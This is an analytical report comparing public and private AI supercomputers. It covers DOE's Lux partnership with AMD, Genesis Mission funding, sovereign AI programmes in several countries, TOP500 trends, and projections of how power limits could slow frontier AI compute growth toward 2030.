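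OLCF operates Lux on DOE's behalf, but this does not establish who owns the hardware. Ownership matters when the machine is retired or if the partners have a dispute.

Lux offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, equal to about 400 of its 500 or so nodes running continuously. Half of that time goes to the Genesis Mission and half to paying customers, including AMD. AMD will use its share for development and testing, and will offer some of it to partners it chooses. As Lockwood understands it, AMD buys this time from the laboratory at a price that covers costs.

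At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, the paid half is worth about $28 million a year. Customers must buy at least 175,000 node-hours per six months, or $2.8 million at that rate. Five customers of that size would fill the paid half, so that half is not meant for university groups or small start-ups. If all 297 projects in the mission's first year split the shared half equally, each would get the equivalent of five or six GPUs running all year, although they can also use other DOE machines and donated cloud time.

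The list of partners has changed since the announcement. OLCF's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) included Oracle's cloud infrastructure in the plan for Lux. Lockwood noticed that references to Oracle quietly disappeared around early 2026. It is unclear why, or whether anyone had to make up for a lost contribution.

### How much time did the partnership save?

DOE announced Lux in October 2025 and promised it for early 2026. By July 2026, AMD expected the first funded projects to start in October, and the machine was live in November. Lux took about 13 months from announcement to opening, more than half a year late but still far quicker than Discovery.

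However, this comparison overstates the benefit of the partnership model, because AMD was already selling the MI355X when DOE announced Lux, while the MI430X for Discovery was still in development. Lux is also a much smaller machine, and it went into a laboratory that had space, power and staff. Most of the time saved probably comes from choosing a finished product, which a government can also do with an ordinary contract. The partnership may also have helped, since AMD's money let DOE start without waiting for Congress to fund the whole machine. xAI got 25 times as many GPUs running in 122 days with its own money, though it did not have to fit them into a shared laboratory.

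Lux supports Kubernetes, the software that cloud companies use to keep services running, alongside the usual queue for batch jobs. A laboratory might not have specified Kubernetes five years earlier, but it should make it easier to offer a permanently available model than it was on Argonne's Sophia. However, nodes running permanent services are not available for large training runs, and OLCF warns that jobs on the full system may get fewer than 4,000 GPUs.

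### Where the money comes from

The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives the largest figure attached to the mission. That sum covers commitments by about 15 federal agencies. Scientific American reports that the money is for research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities, so the total is not a budget for AI clusters. According to AIP, the Defense Department said it was on track to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and over $1.3 billion later. If both sums count towards the total, they make up as much as 30% of it.

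DOE's own research money is much smaller. In December 2025 it announced $320 million for AI projects, mostly at national laboratories, as Zhang reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025). An open call for proposals worth $293 million followed in spring 2026. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists the 278 winners:

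| Led by | Projects |
|---|---|
| Universities | 168 |
| National laboratories | 87 |
| Companies | 19 |
| Non-profit organisations | 4 |

DOE set aside over $250 million for these awards, or roughly $0.9 million each. Their sizes vary widely, and one three-year project on nuclear energy gets $60 million. DOE could still cancel a selected project's award during negotiations. In October it added 12 larger awards totalling $159 million, for work such as a digital twin of a fusion device and the design of enzymes. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first-year total at 297 projects.

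*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that companies had pledged $2.5 billion by November. Much of this is computing time, access to models and tokens (here, prepaid use of a model) rather than cash. Google offered $40 million in tokens and cloud credits. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) breaks Microsoft's $60 million into $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million of engineering and support. A company presumably values its credits at list price, which is more than they cost it to provide. Researchers who build their work around one company's cloud may have to pay that company when the credits run out.

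The administration asked for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. Until Congress agrees on a budget, DOE is funded by a temporary law that holds spending at 2026 levels and expires on 11 December. The $1.2 billion would cover about a seventh of the cost of a machine like Solstice, assuming the same cost per chip as Colossus 2, so DOE needs a company to pay for most of a cluster that size if it wants one soon.

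### Is Genesis taking money from other science?

One complaint about the mission's funding is that there is too little of it. *ISC'26 recap* calls the mission a "largely unfunded mandate" and repeats a rumour that the $293 million call drew 10,000 proposals. If so, fewer than 3% won an award, and the other teams spent weeks on unsuccessful applications. Lockwood, who wrote the recap, works for a company that sells AI storage, but that would more likely encourage praise for a large AI programme than criticism of it.

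The other complaint is that the money comes out of existing research. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, called this a "Genesis tax" on DOE's other programmes. Liu (2026), in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, likewise contrasts the call for proposals with significant budget cuts at the agencies leading the government's AI work.

Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary for science who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that a lack of money keeps it from having the impact it should, and named Congress as the top priority. In an interview with Zhang, Gil disputed reports that the office is diverting research funds to Genesis. Wright argues that money for Genesis still supports the existing programmes because AI tools apply in every field.

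Wright's argument is true of some projects but does not really answer Foster's concern. A physicist who loses a grant for an experiment does not get it back when a colleague wins one to build an AI model of the same experiment. While DOE's total budget stays flat, extra money for Genesis must come from other work unless Congress had already set it aside. Foster's concern therefore seems well founded for 2026, although the size of any shift depends on which budget lines paid for the awards. A larger appropriation for 2027 could remove the conflict, which is presumably why Gil spends so much time with Congress.

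### What the government gives up

A government that buys a finished product cannot influence its design. This matters most for 64-bit floating-point arithmetic (FP64), which simulations rely on. *ISC'26 recap* argues that the market for chips optimised for FP64 is too small to sustain a product line, and that only AMD still makes something like one. DOE's orders also matter less to vendors than they once did, because AI companies now buy far more chips. DOE's Lux has about 4,060 GPUs, while xAI put at least 440,000 chips into Colossus 2.

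Lux is a decent machine for simulation. Each MI355X delivers 78 teraflop/s in FP64, more than NVIDIA's H100 and far more than the B300. But AMD had already halved the peak speed of FP64 matrix arithmetic from that of its earlier MI300X to make room for low-precision arithmetic. DOE got decent FP64 performance on Lux because AMD happened to sell a chip that offered it. A similar deal for B300 chips would have produced an AI cluster that could run most simulations only slowly or through emulation.

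Discovery suggests that ordering ahead still gives buyers some influence over chip design. AMD has designed the MI430X with full FP64 hardware for scientific computing, and sells a separate chip, the MI455X, for large AI clusters. Other public centres also want FP64 hardware, so it is hard to prove that AMD included it because of Discovery. But without orders from public centres, AMD would have had little reason to make the MI430X.

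The Los Alamos machines are a less clear case. NNSA says its scientists are designing them with HPE and NVIDIA "from the ground up", but the collaboration it describes concerns NVIDIA's CPU. Galen Shipman, the laboratory's chief architect for such systems, mentions high memory bandwidth as one result, which could be valuable because many of the laboratory's programs spend more time waiting for memory than calculating. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU still relies mainly on emulation for fast FP64. Los Alamos seems to have influenced the CPU but not the GPU, where AI companies spend most of their money.

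Dependence on suppliers is not new, since DOE depended on Intel for Aurora for a decade under a traditional contract. The Lux partnership adds a different problem because AMD is both supplier and customer, with its own plans for the machine's time. If demand for AI computing rises, AMD will value its share of that time more just when researchers want more time themselves.

DOE's present mix therefore looks sensible. It uses partnerships for AI clusters, whose chips companies will develop anyway, and places orders years ahead for machines that must also run simulations. It would be a mistake to buy every machine through partnerships just because Lux moved quickly. The missing terms are a more immediate problem, because Congress can hardly judge whether half of Lux was a good bargain without knowing what DOE paid for it.

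## How public and private machines compare

On paper, the largest public machines are not hopelessly far from being able to handle frontier training. The last column below gives the number of days each machine would take to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, assuming the run uses the whole machine at 40% utilisation with no failures.

| Machine | Owner | Chips | BF16 peak (exaflop/s) | Megawatts | Cost | Years to service | Days for 10^26 |
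|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | US (DOE) | 37,632 MI250X | 14 | 25 | $0.6 billion | 4 | 201 |
| Aurora | US (DOE) | 63,744 Max 1550 | 27 | 39 | $0.6 billion | 10 | 108 |
| El Capitan | US (DOE) | 46,080 MI300A | 45 | 30 | $0.6 billion | 5 | 64 |
| JUPITER | EU and Germany | 23,536 GH200 | 23 | 16 | €0.3 billion | 2 | 124 |
| Alps | Switzerland | 10,752 GH200 | 11 | 7 | – | 3 | 272 |
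| LineShine | Shenzhen centre | 45,360 LX2 | 11 | 42 | – | 3 | 266 |
| Lux | DOE with AMD | 4,060 MI355X | 10 | about 10 | – | 1 | 289 |
| Llama 3 cluster | Meta | 16,384 H100 | 16 | about 25 | about $0.6 billion | – | 179 |
| Colossus, March 2025 | xAI | 200,000 H100 and H200 | 200 | 300 | $7 billion | 0.3 | 14 |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | xAI | 440,000 GB200 and GB300 | 1,100 | 946 | $36 billion | 0.7 | 3 |

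Each peak is the number of chips multiplied by the maker's rating, except for Aurora's, which uses the 420 teraflop/s that Argonne measured on one GPU. Using Intel's rating for that chip, which is about twice as high, would halve the 108 days. Most of the power figures for the public machines are their draw during HPL, while xAI's are capacity. Meta's power and cost are estimated from Colossus's per-chip figures. The years are counted from contract, announcement or start of work to first use, and for xAI they cover only the first 100,000 or so chips. Google is missing because it has not published how many chips its Gemini runs used.

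El Capitan could do the arithmetic in about two months, Aurora and JUPITER in about four, and Frontier in under seven. A real run would take longer. El Capitan would need 97 days at 80% goodput and the 33% utilisation that the Apertus team achieved. Meta trained Llama 3 on a cluster with about a third of El Capitan's peak performance.

Price does not seem to be the main obstacle either. El Capitan cost about $13 million per exaflop/s of BF16 peak, and Colossus 2 about $33 million. The comparison favours El Capitan, because its price excludes the building and was set in a 2019 contract, before AI companies bid up the price of chips. But governments buy far fewer chips. The seven public machines in the table together have about an eighth of Colossus 2's peak.

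### Why no public centre has done it

The largest public training run in these cases, Apertus 70B, used about 7% of 10^26 operations.

A national machine has to serve many projects. The INCITE competition allocates about 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora. A 108-day run on all of Aurora would use half of its INCITE time for a year, and a 201-day run on all of Frontier would use more than 90% of Frontier's. El Capitan would be quickest, but it is for classified weapons work.

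Before the final run, developers also train many smaller models to choose the data mix, learning rate and architecture, and some large attempts fail. If this extra work took three times as many operations as the final run (an illustrative figure), El Capitan would be busy for 256 days instead of 64. The Apertus team had no time for such tests at full scale, which probably hurt its 70B model. DeepSeek-V3 is a much stronger model, but its pretraining used half as many operations as Apertus 70B's. It activates 37 billion parameters per token and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3×10^24 operations.

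The people who can do this well are expensive. In *From Leader to Fast Follower*, a set of slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Grider (2025) warns that staff can double their pay elsewhere without leaving their homes, and that keeping the best may be impossible. In *HPC In An AI World*, a commentary on an essay of the same name, Lockwood asks how many government researchers and system architects have left permanently for every thousand GPUs the US government plans to install.

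Data is a smaller obstacle for the main training run, since Apertus lost only a few percent of its text to opt-outs. It becomes a bigger obstacle after that run, because companies learn from how millions of people use their models. Public laboratories have large scientific datasets, but these are scattered across fields and formats. Lockwood doubts that merging them is worth the effort unless scientists also accept models that learn from data instead of solving physical equations. One such weather model takes a minute on one GPU to roughly match a forecast that a physics model takes hours to produce on several GPUs.

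Public machines also fall behind between purchases. A typical centre gets a new machine every five years or so, as Lockwood observed in 2025, while the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year in Pilz and colleagues' data. If that growth continues, a public machine that equals the world's best on its opening day will have about a hundredth of the leader's speed five years later. Pilz and colleagues do not count new systems below that level as AI supercomputers. In practice, public machines start out behind. JUPITER's GPU design was already three years old when the machine passed an exaflop/s, and Lockwood describes scientific centres as "second in line" for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, after the big AI buyers. Centres cannot always get the newest chips sooner by spending more, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft design some of the most advanced AI chips themselves.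 Dongarra and colleagues point out that often only the companies' own teams and a few partners can use the newest ones.

Public centres also take fewer risks with a new machine. Some spend a year on acceptance tests and negotiate hundred-page contracts. An AI company starts using the machine and fixes problems as they arise. If the machine does not suit its intended purpose, the company uses it for inference. Lockwood says that some AI supercomputers worth billions of dollars were obsolete before they opened, and that their owners lost only some money and a little time. A public centre would find it hard to explain such a loss to a parliament.

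In *SC'26 recap*, Lockwood (2026) found nobody in scientific computing as ready for AI agents as industry is. He describes a Harvard study that sampled the programs running on shared login computers five times a second. Agents called file utilities 49 times as often as people did and ran 5.9 times as many searches through whole directory trees, which can slow the file system for everyone. Most of these agents learned on laptops and in isolated test environments, where their activity doesn't affect other users.

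### Who owns AI computing

In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a public machine with 27,648 GPUs. By March 2025 it was Colossus, with more than 50 times the performance. Over those years, the private share of AI computing in Epoch AI's data rose from 40% to 80%.

Epoch AI estimates that total public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year and private capacity by 2.7. At those rates, the public share would fall to about 12% after six years, so the growth rates agree only loosely with the rounded shares. Pilz and colleagues report almost the same rates, 1.9 and 2.7, for the leading systems in each sector rather than for total capacity.

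The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing. It relies on company announcements, TOP500 entries and other public sources, and includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. Google's TPUs are badly underrepresented because the company discloses little about where it installs them, while public centres tend to announce their machines. The true public share in 2025 was therefore probably below 20%. The owners of a machine are also not always its users, since researchers can rent private machines and companies can buy time on public ones.

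Newer figures come from Epoch AI's *hyperscalers control most compute*, which instead tracks who acquires chips. It finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The other 29% has to cover xAI, smaller cloud companies, most Chinese firms and every government, so little of it can be public. The method misses some owners, and it converts all chips to H100 equivalents by their peak 8-bit speed, which can be a poor guide to their performance on a given task.

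### A TOP500 with 27 new machines

Only 27 systems on the November 2026 list were new, which TOP500 calls the lowest number ever by a wide margin. A year earlier there were about 45, based on The Next Platform's (2025) report that the 11 new machines without accelerators made up 24.4% of all new systems.

The combined HPL speed of the 500 systems on the Top500 list rose by 4.4% in six months to 19.57 exaflop/s, according to *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), a Russian trade report from Открытые системы. That is about 9% a year. The five exascale machines make up 38% of the total. The minimum speed needed to get on the list rose faster, by 7.3%.

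Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the low turnover to AI data centres taking up new hardware. This is plausible and fits Lockwood's account of the queue for Blackwell chips, but it is unproven. Erich Strohmaier, one of the list's founders, said when presenting the November 2025 edition that growth had slowed tremendously but that there was no proof of the reason. Tight budgets and centres keeping their machines for longer could produce the same pattern.

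Most AI clusters never appear on the list, so the slowdown does not mean that the world is building fewer large computers. Microsoft's Eagle is an exception. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls running HPL a distraction for private owners. The equipment at Colossus 2 costs about $20 million a day, so a four-hour HPL run on the whole site would cost over $3 million, not counting the tuning needed for a good score.

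The score might also be embarrassing. A cluster of 440,000 NVIDIA B300 chips would have a theoretical FP64 peak of only 0.53 exaflop/s, at 1.2 teraflop/s per chip. Even at that peak, it would rank eighth, behind a machine owned by an Italian oil company. Software emulation could greatly increase the speed, but the TOP500 rules do not allow it.

### Sovereign AI programmes

Sovereign AI means AI computers and models that a country controls, so that no foreign supplier can cut off its access. The idea became more urgent on 12 June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models were available again on 1 July, according to a Lawfare analysis, but other governments had seen how quickly access could end.

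The table lists the main programmes outside the US and China. The figures come from announcements by the governments and centres up to the end of 2025, so some plans have probably changed since.

| | Main aim | Largest public AI machine | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Computing time for start-ups and researchers, then training of very large models | JUPITER, 23 exaflop/s in BF16 | Up to five gigafactories with about 100,000 chips each |
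| United Kingdom | Computing for research and domestic AI firms | Isambard-AI, 5.4 exaflop/s | 20 times the public capacity by 2030 |
| Canada | Domestic computing for researchers and companies | Clusters of hundreds of GPUs | A large public machine, as part of a C$2 billion programme |
| Japan | Domestic models, and science with AI | ABCI 3.0, 6 exaflop/s | FugakuNEXT, around 2030 |
| South Korea | National models close to the frontier | 8,496 GH200s on order, 8 exaflop/s | Up to 50,000 government GPUs |

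The European Union is furthest along with services. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 AI factories, which are existing or new supercomputer centres with staff who help companies use them. The gigafactories were still a plan, with 76 expressions of interest but no chosen sites. The European Commission wants to raise €20 billion for them, or €4 billion each if there are five. Each would probably cost about as much as Solstice ($8 billion), so private partners would have to contribute a lot of money. Five gigafactories would have slightly more chips in total than Colossus 2 had in June 2026.

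The British government plans to go from 21 "AI exaflops" to 420 by 2030. The figure of 21 is Isambard-AI's 8-bit speed in a mode that skips zeros, which is about four times its ordinary BF16 speed. Converted to BF16 in the same way, the 2030 target is roughly 105 exaflop/s, half of what Colossus had in March 2025. Separately, Edinburgh is to get a £750 million national supercomputer.

Canada splits its computing funds between public machines (up to C$1 billion), private data centres (up to C$700 million) and help for smaller firms buying computing time (up to C$300 million). Japan also subsidises domestic cloud companies that buy GPUs. RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, is developing the FugakuNEXT supercomputer with Fujitsu and NVIDIA for both simulation and AI.

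South Korea has the most ambitious aim for its models. In August 2025 it picked five teams, to be narrowed down in regular elimination rounds, and asked them to reach at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. But in 2025 no company bid in two rounds for a national AI computing centre in which the state wanted a 51% stake. A consortium led by Samsung SDS bid only after the government dropped its demand for a majority.

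These countries want shared investment for much the same reason DOE did with Lux, and have similar trouble agreeing on terms. At the supercomputing conference in November 2025, EuroHPC's head of infrastructure spoke of the "need for public-private partnerships" to build the gigafactories, but Lockwood noted that nobody defined what such partnerships meant.

### What should public machines be for?

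The most ambitious answer is for governments to match the frontier. South Korea's target for its models and the Commission's hopes for the gigafactories both come close to this. In *HPC In An AI World*, Reed (2026) calls on governments to treat advanced computing as a strategic utility, with coordination and investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Few other proposals are as large, although Reed does not ask governments to copy the companies' clusters.

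Supporters of national frontier models can argue that only a country with its own can be sure of having the best, and that developers could stop releasing open models. The obvious difficulty is cost. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading machine of 2030 would need two million chips, 9 gigawatts of power and $200 billion of hardware. The Apollo programme cost roughly $300 billion in today's money over more than a decade, so one such machine would cost about two thirds as much and be outdated within a few years. Lockwood objects that Apollo had a defined end, while a country keeps consuming computing as it does oil. He would rather governments invested in people. He cites DeepSeek as evidence that clever developers can do a lot with few chips, and the comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and Apertus supports this.

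*ISC'26 recap* reports a consensus among those at the June 2026 conference that sovereign machines in Britain, Canada and Europe should keep critical services such as defence and energy running if access to American AI ends. Keeping this reserve is a cheaper aim than replacing American AI, which the machines are not meant to do.

If Isambard-AI were used as such a reserve, its 5,448 GPUs would make 681 servers of eight. If each server generated 1,070 tokens a second, as a busy server did with a 70-billion-parameter model, together they could generate about 63 billion tokens a day. The agent task in the section on energy per prompt generated 20,000 tokens, so this would be enough for about three million tasks, or about 900,000 after allowing for the repeated processing of the context. That is ten tasks a day for each of 90,000 people, which could be enough for the people who run a power grid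 and an army's logistics, but not for a working population of more than 30 million.

The reserve also needs a good model, already downloaded and tested, and staff who can run it as a permanent service. According to *ISC'26 recap*, public centres are at least one generation of machines away from being as secure as AI clouds. Some of the enthusiasm is also salesmanship, since by Lockwood's count 12 of the 20 conference sessions on AI sovereignty were vendor pitches.

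Dongarra and colleagues, Reed among them, would concentrate on science. They accept that laboratories can no longer lead the hardware market under current procurement rules, so science should use the hardware built for AI where it can and develop new designs where it must. Their measure of success is

joules per trusted solution = total energy used ÷ number of results that pass an agreed test

Suppose engineers have 1,000 candidate designs and fully simulating each one takes 1,000 kilowatt-hours (all figures here are illustrative). Simulating them all takes a million kilowatt-hours, or about 83,000 per passing design if 12 pass. If an AI model first screens all 1,000 at one kilowatt-hour each and engineers fully simulate only the best 20, the total is 21,000 kilowatt-hours. If ten of those pass, that is 2,100 per passing design, about a fortieth as much. The calculation leaves out the energy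 to train the AI model and the two good designs it missed. Dongarra and colleagues want a national programme to cut energy per trusted result to about a hundredth, perhaps with many smaller machines that ordinary grid connections can supply.

The tsunami warning system that won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize shows that a very large problem does not always need the largest machine. Solving its problem by brute force would have taken ten years at a sustained exaflop/s. The team instead divided the heaviest part into 621 independent calculations, each taking about an hour on 512 GPUs, and saved the results. After an earthquake, the system needs under 0.2 seconds on 128 nodes.

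Lockwood disagrees with Dongarra and colleagues about new hardware. He thinks paying for special designs is "just swimming upstream with more conviction", and that scientists should change their methods to suit the hardware on the market. He is probably right about most AI-related work. But some simulations still need fast 64-bit arithmetic, and public orders probably helped to keep it in AMD's MI430X.

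For most countries, science and an emergency reserve look like better uses of public money than competing with xAI or Google. One machine can do both jobs, running research in normal years and critical services in an emergency, provided that the centre practises the switch. The choice of chip is harder, since a centre that wants both has to look for something like the GH200 or AMD's chips, even if a pure AI cluster would answer more requests for the same money.

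## What these limits imply for the pace of frontier AI

Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the largest AI machines grew fairly steadily from 2019 to early 2025, by a factor of 2.5 a year. Power needs doubled each year, and hardware cost rose 1.9-fold. Each year the machines had 1.6 times as many chips, and each chip was about 1.6 times as fast. Performance per watt rose only 1.34-fold a year, so most of the growth in performance came from using more electricity.

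### The trend to 2030 and what companies have built since

The projection for June 2030 continues these rates from Colossus in March 2025. Power doubled about every 13 months, and the two dates are 63 months apart:

300 megawatts × 2^(63/13) = 8,600 megawatts, or about 9 gigawatts

The figures for chips, cost and performance are derived in the same way. Pilz and colleagues thought there would be enough chips, because two million would be between 1% and 27% of world production in 2030. The range is wide because forecasts of production differ 20-fold. They also thought companies could find the money. They expected power to run short first, since 9 gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and no known industrial site used even several gigawatts.

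The first part of this projection can now be checked against Colossus 2.

| | Colossus, March 2025 | Trend for June 2026 | Colossus 2, June 2026 | Trend for June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak (FLOP/s) | 2×10^20 | 5×10^20 | 1.1×10^21 | 2×10^22 |
| Chips | 200,000 | 300,000 | 440,000 | 2 million |
| Site power (gigawatts) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1–1.3 | 9 |
| Hardware cost ($ billion) | 7 | 14 | about 25 | 200 |

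The power figure for Colossus 2 is its IT power plus 20–40% for cooling and power conversion, the range that Epoch AI uses in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The cost figure assumes that hardware makes up about two thirds of the total, based on Epoch AI's estimate that hardware accounts for $30 billion of the $44 billion cost of a typical gigawatt.

Colossus 2 was about a year ahead of the trend, with figures close to those projected for June 2027. Growth has also sped up more generally. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at one site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, while Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Power therefore grew 2.3-fold a year and computing capacity 3.3-fold, so performance per watt improved about 1.4-fold a year, much as before. The faster growth came mostly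 from securing more power, the opposite of what one would expect if power had already become a hard limit.

Growth in the largest AI sites looks slower over the next two years. Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, the largest site under construction, should reach 2.26 gigawatts of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, compared with 1.04 gigawatts at Amazon's New Carlisle, the largest in November 2026. At that rate, power would double every 16 months. In computing capacity, no site in Epoch AI's projections passes Colossus 2 before October 2027. Including cooling, though, Fairwater would need about 2.7 gigawatts, still above the trend's 2 gigawatts for June 2028.

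There is little evidence about the period after 2028, because Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started, and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. A site due to open in June 2030 may therefore not break ground until mid-2028. If the record kept doubling every 16 months after Fairwater, it would reach about 8 gigawatts by June 2030, so the projection is not absurd.

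Forecasts of the power supply differ. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a second-hand summary of an interview, quotes Patel (presumably the chip analyst Dylan Patel) as saying that power will not be a problem because the United States can add 20 gigawatts a year. A single 9-gigawatt site would take almost half of one year's addition. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, cites reports that 40–50% of the US data centres planned for 2026 face delays, and that transformers can take up to five years to arrive in some markets. The largest site in 2030 seems more likely to use 4 to 8 gigawatts than 9, but this is a guess.

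### If the largest site stopped growing

Suppose that the largest site could get no more power, because of a shortage or a law. Its performance could then rise only as fast as performance per watt, or 1.34-fold a year. Its owner would still benefit from better algorithms, which let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Researchers combine the two in one measure:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

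Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. This gives:

- On the old trend: 2.5 × 6 = 15-fold growth in effective compute a year
- With power frozen: 1.34 × 6 = about 8-fold

Because these gains multiply from year to year, growing 8-fold a year instead of 15-fold slows progress by less than half. A company growing 8-fold a year would take ln 15 ÷ ln 8 = 1.3 years, or just under 16 months, to make the 15-fold gain that the trend delivers in a year. By June 2030, three and a half years from now, the frozen site would have about a ninth of the effective compute it would have had on the trend.

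Several things are wrong with this simple sum, and they do not all point the same way.

The factor of 1.34 applies to new machines, so a site with fixed power improves only when its owner replaces the chips. A GPU typically lasts about five years. If the owner replaced a fifth of the site's chips each year, performance would rise by only 7% in the first year (0.8 + 0.2 × 1.34 = 1.07). Replacing all of them every year would raise performance faster but would be prohibitively expensive.

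Better algorithms also need compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research compute grew 1.34-fold in a year instead of 2.5-fold, a company would have 54% of the compute it had planned. With the same labour, software progress would then run at 0.54^0.45 = 76% of its expected pace. A sixfold annual gain would become roughly fourfold, and effective compute would grow about 5-fold a year instead of 8-fold. The exponents are assumptions, and Tadepalli says the conclusion does not depend on this exact equation.

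Some improvements help mainly at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a sparse model design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. If training runs stopped growing, developers would miss part of such gains. Davidson thinks the effect is small over short periods, given how companies probably measure their progress.

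The sixfold estimate may also be too high for some kinds of progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Their runs used at most 10^19 operations and left out reinforcement learning, so they probably miss much of what frontier companies have gained. But the lower the algorithmic rate, the more a freeze on power matters. At 1.9-fold a year, the company whose power is frozen would need 20 months for a year's progress instead of 16.

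A company can, however, get past the limit on a single site by joining several, as Google has already done for its Gemini runs. Single sites also have spare capacity. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading industry machines of 2019 to 2025 had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. The performance those runs needed grew 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would close a tenfold gap with a machine improving 1.34-fold a year in about two and a half years. But the owner would have to take that capacity away from experiments and paying customers.

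### Do better models still need the largest machine?

Lockwood (2026), who worked at Microsoft while it trained a very large model, argues in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that the results did not justify the trouble. His main example is a model that OpenAI released in February 2025 and withdrew that July, evidently GPT-4.5. It cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, so he infers that one copy needed about 120 GPUs instead of eight. Users much preferred OpenAI's first reasoning model, which came out around the same time and was probably trained on a smaller, older machine.

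He also has data from about two dozen recent production training runs. Developers seem to prefer training medium-sized models for hours or days on medium-sized clusters rather than training huge models for months. On this view, companies still build giant sites mostly because they planned them when scale looked like the only route. Microsoft, for example, bought the land for Fairwater in 2023, just after GPT-4 showed what a bigger run could do.

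In his account, speed is the one advantage a giant machine still has. A run that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs takes about three days on 100,000. The cost is roughly the same, but the team finds out much sooner if the model is going to fail and doesn't have to watch the machine day and night for weeks.

The strength of the GPT-4.5 example can be checked against figures from Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. The post compares pretraining loss, the model's error in predicting text before any reinforcement learning, with a score that combines many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives these values for OpenAI's models:

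| | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |

The very large model scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, but reinforcement learning, which turned models with the same loss as GPT-4o into o1 and o3, brought 15.5 and then 22 points. This supports Lockwood's view that scaling up was poor value in early 2025, but it does not show that scaling has stopped working, because a developer can also apply reinforcement learning to a larger model.

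Kaplan's position lies between the two. He writes that algorithmic progress accounts for most recent gains, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Yet he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if researchers use most of the compute for experiments rather than the final run.

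A run of 10^26 operations is small by the standards of late 2026. At 40% utilisation, 25,000 of Colossus 2's 440,000 chips could finish it in 46 days using about 54 megawatts of IT power.

The case for scale is that the leading companies still train with more and more compute. Our World in Data reports that the compute used for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate, at 9.4×10^26 operations. A run of that size would take about 25 days on Colossus 2, but nine months on the cluster of 100,000 older chips in the first section's example. Outsiders overestimated the compute behind Claude, so the figure for GPT-6 Astra may also be too high. Even at half that size, the run would need a very large machine or several joined sites.

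Kaplan's statement also covers only "most" of the year's Claude models. Vladimir Nesov, replying in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, suspects that the largest models used more, perhaps 3×10^26 operations, and guesses that Anthropic's next big pretraining run will use about 1.5×10^27. These are an outsider's estimates, and Nesov had just lowered earlier estimates in response to Kaplan's figures.

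Lockwood therefore seems right about most models and most training runs, but too quick to dismiss the largest machine. Total compute matters more than the size of the largest machine. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's disclosed power capacity to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, more than any single site has. A company with ten 200-megawatt sites could run as many experiments and serve as many users as one with a single 2-gigawatt campus. It would mainly lose some convenience in its largest training runs.

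### Which limit binds first

Power seems to be the tightest limit on the largest single site in late 2026, followed by chips, money, build time and failures. For the industry's total compute, the tightest limit is probably chips.

Companies can pay to avoid the wait for a grid connection, as xAI did with its gas turbines, so power mainly limits where and when they can build, rather than whether they can. In a model from a Stanford course, energy is the limiting factor because it grows only 15% a year, and usable compute can grow no faster. That cannot be right yet, since the record for compute at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year. AI still uses little enough electricity that it can grow by taking a larger share of the supply, though the argument for an energy limit will become stronger as that share rises.

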